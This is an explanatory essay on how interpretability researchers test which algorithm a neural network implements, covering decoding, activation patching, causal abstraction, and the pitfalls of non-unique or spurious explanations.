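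The difference between scores is more convincing evidence. For most processes, decoding worked better on the original sequences than on these simplified ones, and the gap was generally larger where theory predicted it would be. In two of the families, the decoders also recovered more about the belief state than any linear function of the true next-letter probabilities could.

The models' answers did not reflect some of this information. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as an observer who knows the process but sees only the last three to five letters. In most cases, a decoder trained on a model's activations predicted the next letter better than the model did. When Balcells and colleagues altered the activations to insert a belief state, predictions shifted towards the ones that state implies. They couldn't establish whether the information that matters only for later letters affects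 later predictions. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) treats decoding and causal tests as separate requirements because a model may not use information that can be decoded from its activations.

### What "containing" a world model means

A related argument starts from an agent's choices rather than a network's predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, one can reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices alone. The model gives the probability that each action, in each state, leads to each possible next state.

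They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent can always see which state it is in, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

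The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a hatch 30% of the time. The agent must press it 100 times and bet on whether the hatch will open at most r times or more than r times. Its choice of action reveals which bet it has made. When r is 28, "more than 28" is the better bet, with a 62% chance. When r is 30, "at most 30" is better, with a 55% chance. As r increases, an optimal agent switches bets at the median number of openings, which is 30 here, so the switch reveals the probability to within about 1/n. An agent with a δ of 0.2 might switch at 29 or 31, because the two bets are almost equally good there.

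In general, if the true probability is P, the error in the recovered value is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

When P is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, this limit falls from 0.16 at n = 21 to 0.07 at n = 101. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore encode the environment more accurately.

The argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, and the answer is the same whether two actions have success chances of 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even rough limits on these probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind.

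They also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. All of their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

But "contain" has a weak meaning here. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet all the assumptions, and a researcher could recover the 30% from the point where its entries switch from one bet to the other. Yet no entry is a probability, and the table does no planning. The researcher can get the figure only by comparing the choices for many different goals. A network could likewise make all these choices without representing the figure in its activations while it pursues any one goal. This is a weaker result than finding a belief state in the activations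 that a single sequence produces. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

The proof also requires an unusual competence. It wouldn't apply to a robot that is excellent at reaching any room in a building but poor at judging whether a hatch will open more than 30 times in 100, because the method relies on the agent making such judgements well. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but this is less of an obstacle, since *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

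## What do experiments inside the network add?

Reading a network's activations can help distinguish procedures that give identical answers. Changing the activations while the network runs provides stronger evidence, because it tests whether the network uses the information in them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence with a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On the lowest rung, a researcher observes that certain activations and a behaviour occur together. On the middle rung, the researcher changes the activations and the behaviour changes too. The top rung concerns what would have happened on one input if the activations had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. For instance, one layer's activations might predict that a language model is about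 to refuse a request only because an earlier layer causes both the activations and the refusal.

### Attention patterns and induction heads

The easiest thing to read in a transformer is how each position divides its attention among the earlier ones. The best-known attention pattern comes from the *induction head*, a circuit first identified in language models that uses two attention layers. Suppose the current symbol is A, and earlier in the sequence B followed A three times and C followed it once.

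1. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies its symbol. Every position now carries its own symbol and the previous one.
2. In the second layer, the current position attends to positions whose previous symbol was A. These contain B, B, B and C.
3. The second layer averages what it finds there, which gives B a share of 75% and C a share of 25%.

These are the frequencies with which each symbol has followed A, which is nearly all that Laplace's rule for pairs requires. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found that transformers trained on Markov chains form such circuits in stages. The networks first gave every symbol equal probability, then used the frequencies of single symbols, and later switched abruptly to pairs. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) adds that attention can give some weight to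 positions whose context matches only partly, so the head computes a smoothed estimate instead of just copying.

An attention pattern shows where information could come from, but not what the network does with it. A transformer that predicts coin tosses might spread its attention evenly over all of them. It could be counting heads, as the counter and the table require, or gathering the evidence that the grid requires.

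### Removing part of a coin predictor

*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution, often by replacing its output with its average over many inputs. If the predictions get worse, the network was relying on that component, but this may not show what the component did.

Ablation that replaces stored values with their averages doesn't distinguish the counter, the grid and a network that keeps only its finished prediction, because all three then predict 0.5. The counter's tally of heads averages 16 over sequences of 32 tosses, so its prediction becomes 17/34, or 0.5, whatever the tosses were. The grid's weights become equal again because the posterior averages out to the prior. The third network gives 0.5 because that is its average prediction.

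### Swapping a count between sequences

In an *interchange intervention*, often called activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input (the base) but replaces some of its activations with those from another input (the source). This is a more demanding test than ablation because the researcher must predict which new answer the network will give.

Suppose some activations seem to hold the number of heads. The base has 5 heads in 32 tosses, and the source has 12 heads in 20. The researcher copies only those activations from the source into the base.

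| What the copied activations hold | Prediction after the swap |
|---|---|
| The number of heads | 13/34, or 0.38 |
| The finished prediction | 13/22, or 0.59 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6/34, or 0.18 |

The two sequences need to have different lengths. If both had 32 tosses, copying the number of heads and copying the finished prediction would have the same effect.

If the answer is 0.38, and swaps between other sequences work equally well, the network isn't running the grid as the first section described it. Each of the grid's thousand weights depends on both heads and tails, so no group of them holds only the number of heads. Copying all the weights would give 0.59.

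The result fits the counter but doesn't rule out the table, which also tallies heads and tosses and has an entry of 0.38 for 12 heads in 32 tosses. The two procedures differ only in how they get from the tallies to a prediction. A swap could create an impossible pair, such as 12 heads in 8 tosses, for which the table has no entry. But a network's response to that unnatural state would be hard to interpret.

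A different version of the grid could also pass. Apart from rescaling, the logarithm of the weight for a candidate θ is

heads × log θ + tails × log(1 − θ).

If a network stored these logarithms, some combination of its activations would give the number of heads. A researcher who searched for such combinations could swap that number successfully, even though the network would still be keeping a weight for every candidate.

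### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines in general terms what such a test must show. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from others. An *alignment* then assigns each variable its own group of activations and a way to translate those activations into a value of the variable. The researcher ignores any activations left over.

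The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing the activations always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. In the coin example, copying the activations for 12 heads into the network must have the same effect as setting the algorithm's tally to 12.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that receives two pairs of shapes and must answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether each pair matches. Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source, the first pair is a square and a triangle. Copying the first variable from the source makes both variables record a mismatch, so the answer should change to "true".

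With three shapes there are only 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source. Geiger and colleagues built the network by hand to follow the algorithm, and used code to confirm that the network and the algorithm agree after every swap. When researchers trained a network on the same task, the algorithm was not apparent from its weights. They found the two variables by looking in combinations of units instead of single units.

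Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses this measure for the language model Alpaca. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy, so comparing behaviour alone is the weakest form of this test.

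### Networks that count differently

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) describes a test much like the one for the coin predictor. The networks saw between 1 and 20 symbols, then a signal, and had to produce the same number of response symbols before stopping. The researchers trained LSTMs, similar networks called GRUs, and transformers with one or two layers, and analysed those that were right more than 99% of the time.

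The LSTMs and GRUs kept a single count, which rose as symbols arrived and fell with each response. If such a network has received ten symbols and produced three responses, its count is 7. Replacing that with a count of 4 from another sequence should make it produce four more responses instead of seven. These swaps worked very well in some networks but only approximately or not at all in others, and seemingly minor changes to the task made a large difference.

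The transformers solved the task by recomputing the answer at every step from all the symbols so far, rather than keeping a running count. In effect, they added 1 for each original symbol and subtracted 1 for each response. Grant and colleagues also proved that a transformer with too few attention layers cannot rely on a running state. Some transformers partly used a symbol's position in place of the count, until the researchers added filler symbols to the training sequences so that the two no longer matched.

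A coin predictor built like these transformers could fail the interchange test even though it counts heads correctly. Changing the count at one toss would not affect the count at the next, because the network would recount from the first toss each time. Failing the test would therefore rule out a running tally, but the network could still be counting.

### Four predictors for Markov chains

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) compared transformers with rival ideal observers and ran experiments inside the same networks. They used the ten-symbol Markov chains from Park and colleagues' earlier study. Their transformers had two layers, each with one attention head and a *feedforward block*, a small network that processes each position separately. In the main experiment, they trained on sequences of 256 symbols from K chains, with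 K between 8 and 1,024.

The researchers again compared the networks with four predictors. Each predictor either memorises or generalises, using either single symbols or pairs of symbols. The differences between the predictors are easiest to see in an example with two symbols, A and B, and two training chains. One chain switches symbol 90% of the time, and the other repeats its symbol 90% of the time. The sequence so far is ABABA.

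| Predictor | Reasoning | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, pairs | The switching chain is almost certain | 0.90 |
| Memorising, single symbols | Both chains produce A and B equally often, so either is possible | 0.50 |
| Generalising, pairs | B has followed A twice out of two | 3/4, or 0.75 |
| Generalising, single symbols | Two of the five symbols are B | 3/7, or 0.43 |

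To measure how far a network is from each predictor, Gibson and colleagues calculated

D = ½ KL(training chains) + ½ KL(new chains).

Each term is the KL divergence of the network's predictions from the predictor's, averaged over positions and many sequences of that type. Half the measure comes from new chains because a memorising predictor treats every sequence as if it came from a training chain.

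Nearly all the networks began by generalising from single symbols. As in Park and colleagues' study, those trained on few chains then memorised, those trained on many switched to generalising from pairs, and those in between did so for a while before memorising. The switch to generalising from pairs was abrupt, whereas networks trained on few chains moved gradually from memorising with single symbols to memorising with pairs.

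The boundary between networks that start memorising immediately and those that first generalise from pairs was at about 94 chains. The researchers trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different starting weights. Some soon began generalising from pairs and others still had not after 50,000 training steps, so the training data alone did not determine which procedure a network learned.

Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between two circuits, where whichever predicts better early on reduces the pressure to develop the other. To test this, they slowed the first layer's learning to attend to the previous symbol to a tenth of its usual rate, and the boundary roughly doubled. When they instead gave the network the identity of the chain it was seeing, memorising became easier and the boundary rose about tenfold.

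One estimate is that networks trained on more than about 7,000 chains would never switch to memorising. With K training chains, the time before a network began to memorise grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², so it would be four times as long at 6,000 chains as at 5,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorised, put the limit at about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that generalisation can be temporary with fewer tasks and permanent with more, which might help reconcile the conflicting claims about regression networks.

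### What the attention layers were doing

Gibson and colleagues measured the share of attention that the first layer gave to the previous symbol and the share that the second layer gave to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as an induction head would. They also measured the effective number of positions to which each layer attended. This number is e raised to the entropy of the attention shares, so equal attention to four positions gives 4.

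| Behaviour | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind of single-symbol prediction | Spread over the sequence | Not distinctive |
| Memorising from pairs | Previous symbol | Spread over the sequence |
| Generalising from pairs | Previous symbol | Symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one |

The changes in attention coincided with the changes in behaviour across K and training time. This agreement is better evidence than either measurement alone, because the attention measurements don't use the network's predictions.

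### Tracing the circuits

To find out which connections mattered, Gibson and colleagues divided the transformer into 23 connections between its parts. They ablated one connection at a time, replacing its signal with the average over 512 sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. For each proposed circuit, they kept the most important connections and ablated all the others together to test whether the circuit could work alone. After they added or removed a few connections, the circuits reproduced much of the original behaviour.

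When the network generalises from single symbols, its first attention layer averages the symbols and its first feedforward block turns the average into a prediction. When it memorises from single symbols, it combines the same average with the current symbol, and both feedforward blocks help retrieve the stored probabilities. The circuit that generalises from pairs is an induction head, although most of its signals pass through the first feedforward block, which an induction head does not strictly need.

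The circuit that memorises from pairs works differently. The first layer converts each pair of neighbouring symbols into a list of numbers, λ. The second attention layer averages these lists over the sequence to form what the researchers call a *task vector*, φ:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(previous symbol, symbol).

The second feedforward block then combines φ with the current symbol to make a prediction. The first feedforward block is essential because if λ were just a code for one symbol added to a code for the other, the average would depend only on how often each symbol occurred, and the information about pairs would be lost.

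The proposed circuit for memorising from pairs did not work well in networks trained on 64 or 128 chains. Restoring its performance required many more connections, so the proposed circuit is an incomplete description of those networks.

### Swapping the task vector

Gibson and colleagues then ran an interchange intervention on the memorising circuit. They replaced the task vector from one sequence with one from a sequence that another chain had produced. The network predicted with the other chain's probabilities but still used the current symbol of the original sequence. The swap also worked in the networks with 64 and 128 chains.

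In the two-symbol example, suppose the base comes from the switching chain and ends in A, so the network gives B a probability of 0.9. The source comes from the repeating chain and ends in B, so the network again gives B a probability of 0.9. If the task vector identifies the chain, copying it into the base should reduce the probability of B to 0.1, because the repeating chain usually follows A with another A. If the vector instead holds a finished prediction, copying it would leave the probability at 0.9.

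The swap shows that the network uses the task vector to determine which chain produced its input. It doesn't show whether the vector contains a posterior over the training chains or the frequencies of pairs, from which later parts of the network could work out the chain. Gibson and colleagues investigated this with linear decoders. When there were not too many chains for the network's size, the decoders identified the chain better from the task vector than from vectors optimised to store pair frequencies. They never recovered pair frequencies better from the task vector than from vectors optimised to identify the chain. This suggests that the task vector represents a posterior, but the evidence for this comes only from decoding.

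If so, these networks weigh a set of stored hypotheses, which makes them more like the grid than the counter. Averaging over pairs is a suitable way to weigh the hypotheses, because each chain's log-likelihood is a sum with one term per pair.

### When the predictors resemble each other

Gibson and colleagues explain that with many training chains, both single-symbol predictors are fairly similar to a uniform guess, and so to each other. A network's predictions could therefore be close to both at once, so a small divergence from one predictor is poor evidence that the network uses that procedure.

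The attention measurements show when such a network starts to use pairs. They can't separate the two single-symbol procedures, which have the same attention pattern, but the traced circuit can. In a network trained on 1,024 chains, the current symbol had essentially no effect on the early predictions. A network that memorised would need the current symbol to look up what usually follows it, so this one must have been generalising.

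A behavioural test might also work here. Reordering a sequence so that it ends in a different symbol would change the predictions of a predictor that memorises, but not of one that generalises from single symbols. The change could be small, however, when the memorising predictor is close to a uniform guess.

### Two mechanisms for one optimal function

Gibson and colleagues showed that the circuit that memorises from pairs can also generalise. They built a simplified network with a task vector but no induction head. As the number of training chains grew, its loss approached that of the predictor that generalises from pairs, on both training chains and new ones. This required a task vector with at least about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of ten symbols. A vector that size can store the frequency of every pair, and the second feedforward block can read out the frequencies of the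 pairs that begin with the current symbol.

Full transformers gave the same result when their second attention layer had to attend equally to every position, which makes an induction head impossible. Once each position could hold about 100 numbers, these transformers showed all four kinds of behaviour, including generalising from pairs. The standard networks had only 64 numbers per position, which may be one reason they relied on an induction head.

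A network that matches Laplace's rule for pairs could therefore be using either mechanism, or another one. Feder and Urbanke cite work showing that a single layer of Mamba, which has no attention, can implement the same rule.

An interchange intervention should separate the two transformer mechanisms. Suppose B follows A in 8 of 10 cases in the source sequence and follows B in 2 of 10. With two symbols, Laplace's rule gives B a probability of 9/12, or 0.75, after A and 3/12, or 0.25, after B. The source ends in B and the base ends in A. The researcher copies the output of the second attention layer from the source into the base. If that output is a task vector, it carries the frequencies of all the pairs, so the network should look up what follows A and give B a probability of 0.75. If it comes from an induction head, the head has already selected what follows B, so the network should give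 0.25.

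## Can experiments inside the network also pick the wrong algorithm?

Swapping activations between inputs rules out many algorithms that behaviour alone cannot tell apart, but several may still pass. In the coin example, the counter and one version of the grid could both pass. The identifiability problem can therefore remain among the algorithms that pass this test. Similarly, different combinations of prior and loss can explain the same behaviour in a Bayesian model, even when data are plentiful.

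### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

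Some researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces the network's answers on its own, then work out what its units compute. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did this perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for activations that behave as its variables would when swapped. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with 159 ways in total to match them to the network.

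The same unit can seem to compute different functions depending on which of its values count as "off" and which as "on". Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The rest of the network may rule out one reading, but redundant units make this harder. If two units both hold the sum, either can serve as the OR gate in the explanation, and the other then fits both readings.

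Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but neither that nor preferring the simplest explanation solved the problem.

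These totals overstate the number of rival algorithms, because they count the same algorithm in different units as separate explanations. The circuit-first test is also fairly weak, because it runs each circuit with the rest of the network removed. This shows what the circuit can do alone, but not that the whole network relies on it. The swap test result is more troubling, because two different algorithms passed perfectly in the same network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out. They also accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

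### When the translation does the work

Testing an algorithm by swapping requires a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this translation can be arbitrarily complicated, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task that could fit inside it. The proof assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any possible answer. Sutter and colleagues argue that both assumptions are close to true in practice.

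Suppose a network stores every coin toss separately and has memorised a prediction for each sequence. It keeps no tally of heads, but a complicated translation can calculate one from the stored tosses. A researcher takes a sequence of 32 tosses with 5 heads and replaces its tally with 12, the tally from another sequence. The translation must then turn the new tally back into activations, and it can produce ones that make the network output 13/34, the counting algorithm's answer. The swap succeeds because the translation contains the counting algorithm, even though the network doesn't count.

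Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations. In the pair-matching task from the previous section, swaps made with a complicated translation had the predicted result over 80% of the time, even in untrained networks with random weights. Guessing would give about 50%.

They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the right continuation is "Ann". Swaps in untrained models agreed perfectly with a proposed algorithm for this task. This result goes beyond the proof, which assumes that the network can solve the task. Linear translations, which can only rescale activations and add them together, came close to perfect agreement only once a model had learned the task.

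One remedy is to allow only linear translations, but these could miss information that some networks store in nonlinear ways. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the result to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. They argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is acceptable, the claim that an object implements a computation is trivial. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm under a complicated translation. But they deny that this always explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs.

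For example, suppose a child does the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results, they should also succeed with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A translation fitted only to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect success with arrows.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments support this reply. Their complicated translations worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when all the names were new. Researchers should therefore fit a translation on one kind of input and test it on another. This test is more informative than banning all nonlinear translations, although more than one algorithm may still pass it.

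### Linear translations can mislead too

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that even a linear translation can create a variable that the network doesn't have. They chose a deliberately absurd algorithm in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "the woman are".

Suppose one number in a network's activations records the subject's gender, as −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the network ignores it when choosing the verb. A second number controls the verb. It is −1 for both subjects, and the network writes "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. A linear translation can connect the two numbers so that raising the first by 2 also raises the second by 2. Replacing the gender value in a sentence about a man with the value for "woman" then changes the second number from −1 to +1, and the network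 writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, but only because the translation connected two unrelated numbers.

Sutter and colleagues found a translation that worked this way in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They also found one in Llama-3.1-8B for a much more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. These swaps often had the predicted effect. But when the researchers removed the two directions in activation space that the translation used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%.

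This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use those directions to add, although other components may have compensated for their removal. The positions of the activations were also suspicious. When a variable controls the answer, inputs with different values of that variable should already lie in regions that produce different answers, as the singular and plural subjects of ordinary sentences did. But in the two misleading cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer.

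### How many trials a claim needs

Even with a suitable translation, a researcher can test only a limited number of inputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism, for example that some set of at most three units carries a variable. The researcher wants a procedure that asserts a false claim with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism is.

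The answer depends on the *information distance*, D*. This is the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism, θ, from the nearest mechanism, θ′, that would make the claim false:

D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(P(results of a | θ) ‖ P(results of a | θ′)).

Here a is a type of trial, such as a particular swap, and wₐ is the share of trials of that type. The minimum is over false alternatives and gives the one hardest to distinguish from the truth, while the maximum is over mixes of trials and gives the best one. If alternatives get ever closer to θ and none is nearest, the minimum means the limiting value. The KL divergence is in nats.

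If D* is positive, a procedure that is certain to assert the true claim eventually needs an average of at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01 nats, this is 3.0/0.01, or about 300. If D* is zero, no amount of data of that kind helps. Any valid procedure then asserts the claim with probability at most α, even when the claim is true.

Suppose the memorising predictor from the earlier example with two training coins shows only one randomly sampled toss per trial, instead of its probabilities, and a researcher wants to rule out the generalising predictor. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, the two predictors differ by 0.073 nats, so the researcher needs an average of at least 41 trials. After 8 heads, the difference is 0.007 nats and the minimum average is about 430 trials.

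The counter and the table agree on every sequence of up to 32 tosses, so D* is zero for any behavioural test on those sequences, even one that reads the exact probabilities.

He and colleagues built a similar pair of systems, a recurrent network with four noisy units and a chain that passes its input along a single path. Both give the same probabilities for every input at the moment when the answer appears, so behavioural trials at that moment can never tell them apart. They differ in integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness of how much a system loses when it is cut into parts, which is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Recording one internal unit gave expected odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four.

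Internal access can also fail if it is incomplete. In another four-unit network, mechanisms whose integrated information differed by up to 1.13 bits produced identical data when one unit was left unrecorded. More recordings of the other three units under the same conditions would not have helped. To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers needed to record the missing unit, intervene on a hidden unit or take later readings.

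### Equal accuracy, different circuit sizes

He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report *parity*, or whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 were right every time. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units that carried the parity.

For example, the network reads 101 in one run and 100 in another. The researchers copy some units from the second run into the first, then let the network read 010. Without the swap it would answer "odd", because 101010 contains three 1s. If the copied units carry the parity, it should answer "even", because 100010 contains two. A set of units passed if more than 90% of such swaps gave the predicted answer. Two units were enough in ten networks, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

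He and colleagues ran a similar experiment on language models that had to choose between two names. They compared GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance events in training. All six chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. The table shows how many attention heads carried the answer and how many swaps were typically needed to establish the number in the third column as an upper limit.

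| Model | Success of best pair of heads | Heads needed for 90% success | Heads needed for 95% success | Median swaps at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

The five models that differ only in seed have circuits of the same size at the 90% threshold but not at 95%. Circuit size therefore depends partly on where the researcher sets the threshold. In one of these models, the circuit size needed for 95% success went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy hardly changed.

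The number of swaps a claim requires depends on how close the best set of heads is to the threshold. For seed 81, the best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, D* is about 0.043 nats, and the theoretical minimum is about 70 swaps. For seed 343, the best pair is only half a percentage point above the threshold, D* is about 0.00014 nats, and the minimum is about 21,000 swaps. Close to the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of swaps required.

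Researchers often test many sets of heads on the same batch of prompts and report the smallest that seems to pass. With many candidates, one may pass by luck. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The procedure from He et al. accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 tests.

They also applied their procedure to seven larger language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they recorded the claim and how many swaps they expected it to need. They established 220 of 223 claims, and the number of swaps needed fell within the predicted range 89% of the time. Three models from one family could recall capital cities almost perfectly, but the circuit had exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and exactly three in both a smaller and a larger one.

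A researcher can show that three heads are enough by finding one set that works. Showing that no two heads are enough requires ruling out every pair, which took more than 100,000 swaps per model.

### When do two networks run the same algorithm?

These differences in size don't show that the networks use different algorithms. Two networks could both flip a stored parity whenever they read a 1, even if one stores it across two units and the other across three.

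Networks with circuits of the same size can also use different algorithms. One could store the parity in a single unit, and another could use that unit to store the number of 1s, then check at the end whether it is odd. Both would pass the parity swap. To tell them apart, a researcher could compare the unit's activations after the inputs 100 and 111. These have the same parity but different numbers of 1s, so only the counting network must have different activations for them.

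Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its answers on the task, and measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If two networks use the same algorithm, each should resemble the other about as closely as it resembles its own variants. The score is 1 when there is no consistent difference between these two similarities and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variants.

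They calibrated the test on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the transformers' algorithms sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The test therefore detects the smaller differences between sorting methods as well as the larger difference between sorting and counting.

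Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of choosing between two names. Earlier researchers had concluded that the Pythia models share an algorithm and that GPT-2 uses a different one. They had also found that larger Pythia models use more components to run the same algorithm, which is direct evidence that circuit size and algorithm can vary separately. Sun and Toneva's average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But their test compares activations without checking how each network uses them, so a high score is not conclusive evidence that two networks share an algorithm.

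Under one definition, two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Which explanations are equivalent then depends on the translations allowed between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. If any translation is allowed, every network that solves a task implements almost every algorithm for it, so nearly all explanations become equivalent. If none is allowed, moving a variable to a different unit may count as a change of algorithm.

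In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the level of description as a hypothesis. Researchers should look for what stays the same across random seeds and training conditions, because the algorithm may be stable even when the components that carry it out vary. They should also say what operation a component performs, and predict which later activations will and will not change when they alter that component.

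Disrupting a component can mislead researchers about what it does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stops normal singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate effect to disruption of downstream circuits, so the effect doesn't show what the silenced region itself does.

How finely researchers should distinguish algorithms also depends on what they want to predict. Suppose one coin predictor stores the numbers of heads and tosses, and another stores the numbers of heads and tails. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, changing the stored number of heads to 12 makes the first predictor give heads a probability of 13/34. The second still stores 27 tails, so it gives 13/41. The two count as different algorithms if researchers may alter only one stored number at a time. But if researchers may translate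 the stored numbers linearly, they can add heads and tails to get the number of tosses, and the second predictor then also implements the first one's algorithm.

For most purposes, the two could count as the same algorithm. But if neither network can store a number above 50, the one that counts tosses will go wrong at the 51st toss, while the other will keep working until the 51st head or 51st tail. A researcher who wants to know how each network handles long sequences needs to tell them apart.
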